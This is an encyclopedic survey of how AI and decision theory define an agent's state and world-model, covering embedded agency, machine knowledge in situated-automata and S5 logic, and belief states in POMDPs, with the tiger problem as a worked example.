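# An agent's state as its model of the world, and whether that model should include the agent's own code and hardware

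## What is meant by an agent, its state and its world-model

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is something that acts in an environment. The word covers people, dogs, robots, thermostats and trading programs. An agent receives information about its surroundings, keeps some of it, and acts on what it has kept. Much of the theory of agents therefore concerns what information about the world an agent's internal state contains, and how the agent uses that information to predict and decide.

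Two questions about this state recur in the literature. The first is what makes a physical configuration, such as a pattern of charges in a memory chip, encode something that an agent knows. The second is whether an agent's model of the world should include its own memory, its program and the machine that runs them. These are physical parts of the world that can overheat or break, and that people can copy or alter. Whether the model includes them affects what the agent can predict, how it compares its possible actions, and whether it can reason about changes to its own program.

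### The loop of actions and percepts

*Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, divides an agent into a body and a controller. The body has sensors, which turn light or keystrokes into percepts, and actuators, which turn the controller's commands into actions. A percept is what the agent receives at one time step. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, a percept usually consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is everything the agent interacts with through its percepts and actions.

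One textbook example of an agent is a program that keeps a household supplied with toilet paper. Each day it receives a percept consisting of two numbers, the current price and the rolls in stock, and then orders some number of rolls, possibly zero. The order can fail because the shop has run out or the price has changed, and the next day's percept reflects what happened. The agent's history is the sequence of its actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps a history to an action. Under the textbook's policy, the agent orders 48 rolls if the price is below 90% of the 20-day average and fewer than 60 rolls remain. Otherwise, it orders 12 rolls if fewer than 12 remain, and none if there are more.

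*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) writes the history at time t as Hₜ = (A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂, …, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ), where each A is an action and each O an observation. An environment is a function ρ(o | h, a), the probability of observing o after history h and action a. A policy is a function π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated inside, but the agent interacts with it only through actions and observations, so ρ is all that matters to the agent.

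*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, and accepts that this makes an agent the same thing as a policy. Two programs in different languages, on different machines, are then the same agent if they assign the same probabilities to actions after every history, so the definition leaves out code and hardware. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan regard the theory of agents as underdeveloped. Reinforcement learning has no standard model of an agent comparable to its standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

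### Three senses of "state"

An agent cannot directly run a policy defined on whole histories, because the history grows without limit but the agent's memory is finite. A working agent acts on its **agent state**, which is what it retains from its history, so what it retains limits the policies it can follow. The household agent could store the last 20 prices. Poole and Mackworth also describe a simpler controller that stores only a running estimate of the average price and adjusts it a little each day. That estimate gives more weight to recent prices, so the two controllers will sometimes place different orders.

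Lu and colleagues write the change in agent state as Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁), where U is a random draw that the agent may use in its calculations. They split X into a summary of the agent's current situation, its retained knowledge about the environment (the "epistemic" state), and data it keeps only for its own computations. They illustrate this with a simplified DQN, a neural network that learns to play arcade games from the screen. The last few screen images are the situation summary, while the network's weights and a store of recent experience count as knowledge. In a variant with several networks, the index of the one in use belongs to the third category, since it describes nothing outside the agent.

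The **machine state** is the full physical configuration of the agent's hardware. Its idealised counterpart is the configuration of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the position of the reading head, the contents of the tape and the setting of the control unit together as one state. An ordinary computer stores the program in memory beside the data, so the machine state includes the agent's code. It also includes many details that don't affect the policy. The household agent could store its average price at any address in memory and still order the same number of rolls, so many machine states correspond to one agent state.

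The boundary between an agent's code and its state depends on the design. A DQN's weights are part of the agent state, even though they serve much the same purpose as the hand-written instructions in an older game-playing program. In the formalism, the routine that updates the weights is part of the function f, not the state. If the agent could rewrite that routine, a designer would have to include it in the state.

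The **modelled state** consists of the variables to which the agent's world-model assigns values or probabilities. A world-model is whatever in the agent predicts what will happen in the world, given what the agent does. Poole and Mackworth, in *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of an earlier edition, allow a model to represent the state of the world at one time, how the world changes, or both. Dead reckoning is one extreme, in which a robot works out its position from its own movements and ignores its percepts. Errors from wheel slip accumulate and soon make the estimate useless. A purely reactive agent is the other extreme, mapping each percept straight to a command without updating a model of the world.

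Most designs fall between these. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the agent usually cannot see the environment's own state. An agent may therefore keep a probability distribution over the environment's possible states, given the history. This distribution is usually called a belief state. Poole and Mackworth use "belief state" more loosely, for everything an agent remembers, which is the agent state in the sense above.

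A world-model need not be a separate component of the agent. Richens, Everitt and Abel, in *General agents need world models*, proved that any agent able to generalise across multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the policy alone. It can therefore be hard to tell which variables an agent's model has. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, argue that people who study trained networks must first ask whether a learned internal state is a state of the environment, the agent, or the two in interaction, and only then whether it is a belief state.

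The machine state physically contains the agent's code, but the modelled state may or may not have variables for that code or for the hardware. Every model leaves things out. Poole and Mackworth, in *Designing Agents*, describe a delivery robot that represents rooms, corridors and doors but ignores, among other things, its own size. This omission may do no harm in the middle of a corridor, but at a tight corner the robot's size can determine whether it gets stuck. Much of the disagreement about self-models is over whether leaving out an agent's program and processor is harmless, as in the corridor, or can cause failures, as at the corner.

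### A thermostat with six states

In *Agent Design Space*, Poole and Mackworth define a state of the world as one that specifies both the agent's internal state and the state of the environment. Their small textbook example is a thermostat with two belief states (they use "belief" loosely), "off" and "heating", in an environment with three states, "cold", "comfortable" and "hot". This gives six states of the world, and the thermostat's rule covers all of them.

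| Thermostat's state | Room is cold | Room is comfortable | Room is hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | switch to heating | stay off | stay off |
| Heating | stay heating | stay heating | switch to off |

The middle column shows what the internal state contributes. When the room is comfortable, the heater may be on or off, and someone who knew only the state of the room could not tell which. This is why a model with three states fails to predict the thermostat at that point and a model with six succeeds.

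The six states still leave out most of the thermostat. The table itself is the switching rule, so none of its states represents someone having changed the rule. Nor does any state represent a loose wire that leaves the heater cold while the thermostat is in its heating state. Poole and Mackworth acknowledge that the states may not fully describe the world, and claim only that they are enough to describe what a thermostat should do. Someone repairing the thermostat would need more variables. Including an agent's internal state in the modelled world is therefore a smaller step than including its code and hardware.

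A model can belong to an agent's designer rather than to the agent. A traditional thermostat switches a heater on and off but contains no table of six states, which belongs to the engineer. Poole and Mackworth stress the difference between what an agent knows and what its designer knows, and the thermostat is one of their extreme cases because nearly all the knowledge is the designer's. An engineer can model a thermostat without special difficulty because the two are separate, but an agent that models itself lacks that separation. The thermostat's two-way switch does carry some information, since a heating state in a comfortable room indicates that the room was cold more recently than it was hot. Some theorists hold that a machine's knowledge consists of correlations of this kind.

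### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduced two characters who are now commonly used to explain the issue. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because the game can affect his brain only through the screen and he can treat himself as a single, unchanging source of button presses.

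Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no separate function on which to try one input after another, because the action she takes is itself a fact about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of her situation. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so things can go wrong inside her as well as outside. These features overlap, since, for example, she can improve herself only because she has parts.

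Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Others call them "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, or "decoupled". The standard formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised and uncomputable learning agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that the label applies because AIXI's actions adapt to its percepts, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

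No physical agent is in Alexei's position. Even the human player has a brain that the room can overheat. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires a very long computation, and the box contains a thermometer. If the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0. Suppose the agent's world-model has variables for the box and the prizes but none for its own processor. The processor still heats up, but the model can't represent how the agent's own computation could destroy the prizes.

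Such an agent is both embedded and dualistic, because "embedded" describes where the agent is and "dualistic" describes what its world-model leaves out. In this sense, everything that runs on a physical machine is embedded. Usage varies, however, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reserves "embedded" for agents whose beliefs include themselves. It calls an agent decoupled if its beliefs are about environments, which may contain other agents but not the agent itself. Embedded agents instead hold beliefs about universes, where a universe is a single process that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Both kinds of agent assign probabilities to a set of possible worlds, called the hypothesis class. Many theorems about learning require this class to include, with positive probability, the process that actually generates the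 history, a condition known as a grain of truth.

An embedded agent can still be accurately described as interacting with its environment through a loop of actions and percepts. Lewandowski and colleagues consider worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern of cells. They prove that the pattern is equivalent to a policy interacting with a partly observable environment, provided that the cells able to influence its interior over a given number of steps are exactly the cells that serve as its inputs. A technician who edits a robot's memory directly bypasses its sensors and so breaks this condition, and the division between agent and environment fails for that robot.

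Even where an agent can be separated from its environment, there is some choice about where to draw the line. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (2024) draws it around the agent's "brain" and counts the agent's body among the external states, so a robot can model its arms in detail and still leave out the part that decides. In the experiments of *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), the environment served as a form of external memory for learning agents, so some of what an agent relies on as memory can lie outside the line. Agents also differ in how much the environment can alter what is inside the line. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) observes that a simulated agent's method of choosing actions is typically insulated from the simulated world. It also describes intermediate cases, such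 as an agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. Living organisms are the most exposed, since the physical world can rearrange any part of them.

A self-model is the part of a world-model that describes or predicts the agent itself, and it can cover very different things. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues predict their own future actions, which requires no variable for a circuit or a line of code. The robot at the corner needs to represent its width but not its program. Soares's agent needs to estimate how hot its computing will make it, but could manage without a record of every transistor.

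## When the state of a machine counts as knowledge

An agent that estimates how hot its processor will run stores the estimate as a pattern of charges in memory. Whether that pattern counts as knowledge about heat depends on what it means for a machine to know something. The two main accounts in artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine as simple as a thermostat knows anything, and they lead to different conclusions about what a machine knows about itself.

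### Stored sentences and correlated states

On the first account, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence for that fact in some formal language, or if its logical rules can derive such a sentence from others in its state. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, called this the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach and regarded it as the prevailing view. A robot that stores "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet" knows that the ground is wet, because it can infer that sentence in one step. A traditional thermostat knows nothing on this account, because it stores no sentences.

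In Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the machine's current state. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, define knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and its environment's state, so a machine can know a fact without containing a sentence that states it.

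Poole and Mackworth's thermostat knows something in this sense. Suppose it has just read the room temperature correctly and applied its rule. Since a hot room always turns it off, it can be in its heating state when the room is cold or comfortable, but not when the room is hot. So while heating, the thermostat knows that the room is not hot, but not whether the room is cold.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling developed this account partly because they wanted robots that respond continuously to their surroundings, and a robot that must derive facts from a database while keeping it up to date is often too slow. They therefore moved the logic from the robot to the compiler, the program that turns a designer's specification into a circuit. Wooldridge and Jennings (1994) quote an example from Kaelbling in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a section of their survey of agent designs. The programmer specifies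 that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer also asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. The compiler reasons from these sentences and produces a small circuit that contains none of them. On the first account the finished circuit knows nothing, but on the second, whenever its output bit is on, it knows that the ground is wet.

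Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give a formal definition. They treat a machine as a set of locations, such as the registers of a computer. A "world" w is one possible course of events, and w(a, t) is the value of location a at time t in that world. The meaning of a value v at location a is the set of all world-time pairs at which a has that value:

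Mₐ(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v}

The location carries the information that φ if φ is true at every pair in this set. In one of their examples, a location holds a lower bound on Fred's age. If 18-year-olds can vote, then a location with the value 20 also carries the information that Fred can vote, although nothing in the machine refers to voting. Two locations together carry at least the information that each carries separately, because their joint meaning is the intersection of the two sets. Engineers can therefore design the parts of a machine separately and be sure what the whole machine knows.

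### Global states, runs and the logic S5

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, apply the same idea to systems with several agents, which may be robots, sensors or computers in a network. Each agent i has a local state lᵢ, and the environment has a state e. A global state is the list ⟨e, l₁, …, lₙ⟩. A run describes one complete way the system could evolve by assigning a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The system is the set of all its possible runs.

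A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m. Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state at both. Writing Kᵢφ for "i knows φ" and rᵢ(m) for i's local state at the point (r, m), the definition is:

Agent i knows φ at a point (r, m), written Kᵢφ, if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system where i has the same local state, so that r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).

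What an agent knows depends on how much an analyst includes in its local state. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, mention several options, including the agent's complete history, the contents of its memory, and only its program counter, which marks its place in the program. An agent whose local state includes its complete history never forgets. If the local state includes less, two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the agent then doesn't know which one occurred.

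Knowledge in this sense obeys a logic called S5, because indistinguishability sorts the points of the system into separate groups, one for each local state of the agent. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every point in the group that contains the present point. Since the present point is in that group, the agent knows only truths. If the agent knows φ at one point in a group, it knows φ at every point in that group, and so it knows that it knows φ. If φ is false somewhere in the group, the agent does not know φ at any point in the group, and so it knows that it does not know φ. Under S5, an agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows and every fact that is true at all points of the system.

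The heating thermostat thus knows that it does not know whether the room is cold. This follows from the definition alone, even though the thermostat has no component that inspects its own state. A machine can therefore satisfy S5 without a self-model. Philosophers have objected that S5 describes people badly, because people overlook the consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues accept that its principles are controversial for some notions of knowledge, but not for a notion that concerns only the information a state carries.

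### Alice, Bob and the line between them

S5 does not settle which states of knowledge a real system can reach. Fagin and colleagues discuss two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe the weather and then exchange honest messages about it. Let p be "it is raining in San Francisco". Alice does not know whether p is true. She does know that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is not raining and Bob does not know that it is not. In symbols:

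¬K_A p ∧ ¬K_A ¬p ∧ K_A[(p ∧ K_B p) ∨ (¬p ∧ ¬K_B ¬p)]

This is consistent with S5, but a short argument seems to show that it could never happen. Suppose it is not raining. Then neither robot knows that it is dry. Bob could now send the message "I don't know that it is raining". Alice knows that Bob would know if it were raining, so she would conclude that it is dry. But two robots cannot discover that it is dry by talking if neither knew anything about the weather beforehand, so it must be raining. The same argument works in every situation where Alice has the same information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the description.

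Now let p be "the line between Alice and Bob is up". The line is up, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is up. Alice does not, because she cannot tell whether her message arrived. She does know that if the line is up, Bob has her message and knows that it is up. She also knows that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell whether it failed or she never wrote. This is the state of knowledge that seemed impossible. The argument that it was impossible fails because it relies on Bob's reply reaching Alice even if p is false, and no reply can reach her if the line is down.

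A second version removes that obstacle by adding a separate, perfectly reliable line from Bob to Alice, so that p concerns only the line from Alice to Bob. Bob can now always reply, but Alice can still reach the "impossible" state. The mistaken assumption this time is that talking cannot produce knowledge that neither robot had before. The arrival of "Hello" is evidence about the line, whatever its content. Fagin and colleagues also describe a case that depends on forgetting. Bob tells Alice that he knows whether p is true, and then that he does not know that p is false. If Alice knows that Bob may forget that p is false but would never forget that it is true, she is again in the "impossible" state.

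Fagin and colleagues prove that this state cannot arise if the agents never forget, they start from independent observations of the environment, and the facts they observe have no effect on how the system moves from one state to the next. Under these assumptions S5 is incomplete, because knowledge obeys a further law that S5 doesn't include. If the agents' pooled information rules out some state of the environment, at least one agent can rule it out alone. The broken line violates this law because Alice knows that she wrote and Bob knows that nothing came, which together show that the line is down, but neither of them knows this alone. If any one of the three assumptions fails, systems exist that reach every state of knowledge S5 allows.

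The robots' equipment matters here because it affects what happens next. Weather could too, as in Fagin and colleagues' example of a thunderstorm that interferes with communication. But an agent's sensors, memory and processor always help determine its later states, so a model will be wrong about them if it treats every fact as something the agent merely observes.

### What a machine knows about its own program

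A machine knows any fact that is true at every point of the system. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case of a processor that is in the same local state at all times and in all runs, and even this processor knows all such facts. If every run uses the same program, the facts about the program are true at every point, so the machine knows them trivially, as does a screw in the casing with only one possible state.

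*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) defines the system for a program in this way, as the set of all runs the program could generate in a given setting. In one example, a sender and a receiver communicate over a line that can lose messages. The sender repeats one bit, a 0 or a 1, until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver keeps acknowledging the bit after receiving it. The receiver has only three local states: nothing received, 0 received and 1 received. None of these describes the sender's program, yet the receiver trivially knows that the sender stops once it gets an acknowledgement, and it knows its own program in the same way.

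An agent's knowledge of its own program can make a sensible instruction impossible to follow. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses imagine that every message arrives after exactly five rounds. They instruct the sender to send a bit unless it knows that the receiver will eventually get it. If the sender's program makes it send the bit, the sender knows this and therefore knows that the bit will arrive, so it should do nothing. If the program never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, so the sender should send it. No ordinary program satisfies the instruction. The instruction appeared in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and several months passed before anyone noticed the problem.

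Halpern and Moses solve this by adding runs in which agents depart from their programs. In this larger system, the sender no longer knows which program it is running. Halpern and Moses then rank the runs by plausibility, with those of the actual program first, and say that an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible runs compatible with its state. The sender believes that it will follow its program, but can still consider what would happen if it did not send the bit.

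An agent can therefore fail to know its own program only if the program varies between runs. Suppose we add runs in which an installer has wired the thermostat's switch backwards, so that a hot room turns the heater on. The heating state is now compatible with a hot room. The thermostat no longer knows how it is wired, and it has also lost its only knowledge about the room, which depended on an assumption about its wiring built into the original set of runs. Rosenschein and Kaelbling acknowledge in general terms that the information a state carries depends on constraints on the rest of the system, including the part that chooses actions.

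Suppose the thermostat also stored its last temperature reading. If it were heating after a reading of "hot", it would know that its wiring was reversed, because the correct wiring never produces that combination. After a reading of "comfortable", it would know nothing about its wiring. It could thus learn about its own construction the same way it learns about the room, from states that occur under one possibility but not another.

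A machine can also know a program that varies between runs if its local state includes the program. *Reasoning About Knowledge* describes a game in which one player moves and a second player responds. If the second player's local state records only the first player's move, she responds differently in different runs from the same local state. No deterministic strategy could do this, so the book concludes that the description of her state is incomplete and adds her strategy to it. She then knows her own strategy in every run, while the first player may not.

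Similarly, if a computer stores its program in memory and its local state is the full machine state, any two points it can't distinguish contain the same program. The machine therefore knows its own code, even if the code varies between runs. It also knows everything that follows from the code, including what it would do on every input, because the definition of knowledge puts no limit on self-prediction. If the local state is only the agent state, it may not include the program, and the agent then has to infer the program from its effects.

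Hardware faults raise the same issue. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) studies networks in which any computer may become faulty in any way. A faulty computer may record a message that never arrived, or perform one action and record another. A computer in such a network can never know that it is working correctly, because it could be faulty and still have the same memory.

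*Communication Modalities* (2024) explains that for every situation and every agent, there is another situation in which the agent has the same memory but none of the events or actions in that memory took place. An agent therefore cannot know that any event has happened, even in a run where nothing goes wrong. Schlögl and colleagues prove that this holds even with perfectly synchronised clocks. They define a weaker notion of belief, in which an agent believes φ if it knows that φ is true whenever the agent is working correctly, so each of its beliefs about the world is conditional on a fact about its own hardware.

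### Knowledge that a machine cannot use

In situated-automata theory, a machine can know about itself in a precise but weak sense. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call this knowledge "external". A designer uses the notion to reason about the system, but the machine cannot use this knowledge to answer questions. The designer or analyst also chooses the set of runs, so two engineers could examine the same thermostat in the same state and disagree about whether it knows its wiring, because only one of them had allowed for faulty installation.

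The definition also ignores how much computation it takes to find an answer. Under it, a machine that stores a 1,000-digit number knows the number's prime factors even if it has no routine for finding them, because the factors are the same in every situation in which the machine stores that number. This makes it hard to describe Soares's agent, which risks overheating by running a long computation to crack open a box. If the answer follows from information the agent already has, then by this definition the agent knows it before starting and has no reason to compute anything. Halpern and Moses accept that some applications need a definition that accounts for a processor's computing power.

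The stored-sentence account is better in this respect, at least if it is limited to sentences that the machine has stored or can derive in the time available. A machine can look up such sentences, report them and use them in planning. On that account, however, Kaelbling's circuit has no knowledge, even though another component could use its output bit. The main lesson for whether an agent's world-model should include the agent is that a machine can know its own program in the situated-automata sense while its world-model has no variable for that program. Proving that a machine has such knowledge therefore does not show that it can predict the effects of changing its code.

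Both accounts, as stated so far, are also all-or-nothing. A sensor that is right 99% of the time gives no knowledge in the situated-automata sense, because its reading is compatible with some situation in which it is wrong. Rosenschein and Michal Irani extended the theory to probabilistic correlations, but these are harder to combine than correlations that always hold. A fire might be very likely given that one component registers smoke, but unlikely given that another also registers burning toast. Designers therefore can't work out what each part indicates separately and simply add the results together. Rosenschein and Irani's remedy was to have the designer state bounds on a probability that hold given only part of the machine's state.

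The framework of runs can also include probabilities. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, each player has a probability distribution over the possible runs. Conditioning such a distribution on an agent's history gives a probability for each state of the environment, and together these probabilities are the agent's belief state. If the runs differ in the agent's program or the condition of its hardware, the same calculation gives probabilities for those too.

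## States that keep everything useful for prediction

An agent that recalculated its belief state from its complete history at every step would need more and more memory and time. In many problems it can instead update its old belief state with its latest action and observation, and then discard both. The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by a set of environment states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions:

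- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.

The model works like an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the agent receives o but doesn't see s. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent assigns to state s. After action a and observation o, its new probability for state s′ is:

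b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each environment state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the total probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it gets there, but the other squares look identical. Moving east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At first the agent gives each of the three ordinary squares a probability of 1/3. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so its probabilities for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal,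 they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. By keeping track of its actions and their usual effects, the agent has become fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though that square looks the same as the other two.

### The tiger problem

In another of their examples, now a standard test problem, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Whenever the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger moves to a random door.

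The agent begins with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so only the observation changes this number. After one growl from the left, the new probability is:

(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

After a second growl from the left, it is:

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two readings cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

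| Growls heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

One growl makes it much more likely that the tiger is on the left, but the penalty for opening the tiger's door is so large that the agent still shouldn't open the right-hand one. With only one action left, the agent should open a door if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and otherwise listen. With two actions left, it should listen first whatever it believes, because opening a door moves the tiger and leaves the agent not knowing where it is for the last action. Over an unlimited future, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the sensor were right only 65% of the time, the required difference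 would be five.

The tiger problem has only two states, so a single probability is enough to describe the agent's belief, but a realistic environment may have far too many states for an agent to list. Agents then often approximate the belief state with a set of samples, a method called particle filtering. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) applies this method to the tiger problem. About half of the initial samples place the tiger on the left and half on the right. After a growl from the left, each sample with the tiger on the left gets a weight of 0.85, and each of the others gets 0.15. The agent then draws a new set of samples according to these weights, and about 85% of them place the tiger on the left.

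### Why the agent can discard its history

A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that keeps all the information the data contain about a given question. In a POMDP, the belief state is a sufficient statistic of the history for predicting observations and rewards. For action a, the expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the probability of observing o next is Σₛ Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) T(s, a, s′) b(s). Both depend on the history only through b. The next belief state depends only on b, a and o, so the same holds at every later step. An agent that has heard "left, right", one that has heard "right, left" and one that has just opened a door all have a belief of 0.5, so the same actions would give all three the same probabilities of future observations and rewards.

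A less detailed summary may not be enough. An agent that stored only the tiger's most likely position would be in the same state whether that position had a probability of 0.85 or 0.97, although it should listen at 0.85 and open a door at 0.97.

An agent that keeps its whole history may still use it poorly. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) studies agents that choose actions by giving a language model a written log of past actions and observations. Two logs can imply the same belief state but differ in wording or order, and the model may act differently as a result. Chattopadhayay and Halder built a separate module that calculates the belief state and passes it to the language model in place of the log. On the tiger problem and a simulated network attack, this improved the agent's rewards and the accuracy of its probabilities, and did better than several alternatives,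 including a language model that described its uncertainty in prose.

The belief state is sufficient only if the designer has included the right variables in the environment's state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) mentions problems with delayed observations or actions as an exception. If a robot's motors respond to each command two steps late, two such robots could have the same beliefs about their positions but different commands waiting to take effect, and they would soon be in different places. A designer can solve this by adding the waiting commands to the state. Those commands are stored inside the robot, so even a model meant only to predict position may need variables for part of the robot's hardware.

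### Information states

To calculate a belief state, an agent must know T and O, which a learning agent usually does not. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore consider any agent state X that the agent updates by a fixed rule from its previous value, the latest action and the latest observation. X is an **information state** if it meets two conditions for every history H and action A:

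- It is sufficient to evaluate performance: E[Rₜ | Hₜ, Aₜ] = E[Rₜ | Xₜ, Aₜ]. Knowing the full history would not change the expected reward.
- It is sufficient to predict itself: P(Xₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Aₜ) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Aₜ). Knowing the full history would not improve predictions of the next agent state.

If X meets both conditions, a fixed rule for choosing actions from X can earn as much reward as the best policy that uses the full history. Neither condition is enough alone. An agent that remembers nothing is always in the same state, so it predicts its next state perfectly, but it cannot estimate the reward for opening a door.

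Belief states are information states, but simpler ones often exist. In the tiger problem, an agent can count the growls from the left since it last opened a door and subtract those from the right. This difference determines the belief, so it meets both conditions, and the agent doesn't have to store any probabilities. An information state can also omit predictable details that have no effect on reward. If the growls alternated between high and low, the agent could forget the last pitch under Sinha and Mahajan's conditions, but it would have to remember it under Hauskrecht's older definition, which requires a sufficient state to predict the next observation in full. Other summaries, such as causal states and predictive state representations, are built from predictions of future observations rather than probabilities of hidden states.

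A state that must predict itself has to predict the agent's memory only as far as that memory depends on what the environment does next. The update rule is fixed and always works, so the agent doesn't need a self-model that includes the probability that its memory will fail or that someone will change the rule.

### The cost of retaining too little

An agent in the tiger problem that remembers only the latest growl can never be more than 85% sure where the tiger is. It does better to listen forever, losing 1 per step, than to open doors on that evidence. An agent that keeps the running difference between left and right growls listens about 2.7 times for each door it opens, losing 2.7, and then gains 6.7 on average from opening it. Its net gain is slightly more than 1 per step.

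An agent whose state is not an information state may also need a different kind of policy. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells in which one of two actions moves the agent to the right, for a reward of 1, and the other sends it back to the start, for a reward of −1. The correct action varies from cell to cell, and the agent sees only the cell's colour, which many cells share. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, an agent that never makes a mistake earns a total of 10. The best fixed rule from colours to actions repeatedly makes two correct moves and then a mistake, for a total of about 4. But an agent with a set action for each time step earns the full 10 without remembering any colours.

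In another example, the agent observes nothing and remembers nothing, and the best fixed policy is to choose randomly between two actions, taking one of them about 39% of the time. Random choice can help because such an agent has no other way to vary its actions. An agent with an information state can do as well as possible without a timetable or random choices.

A state that is only slightly deficient causes a limited loss. Let e_R be the average error in the rewards that the agent predicts from its state, and e_X the average error in its predictions of its own next state, with later errors counting for less. Sinha and Mahajan give this bound:

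loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [e_R + γ · e_X · ρ(V)]

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay, and ρ(V) measures how much the agent's estimates of future reward vary between its states. The multiplier 2/(1 − γ) is 20 if γ is 0.9 and 200 if γ is 0.99, so the guarantee is much weaker for an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards. Sinha and Mahajan report that training neural networks to reduce these two errors markedly improved performance in the larger and more complicated of their simulated grid worlds.

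An agent can act optimally even if its state is not an information state. The optimal policy for the tiger problem requires a controller with only five states, one for each difference from −2 to 2. Because the controller has no state for a difference of 3, it isn't enough to predict what would happen if the agent kept listening after reaching 2. This doesn't make the policy worse, because the agent always opens a door at that point.

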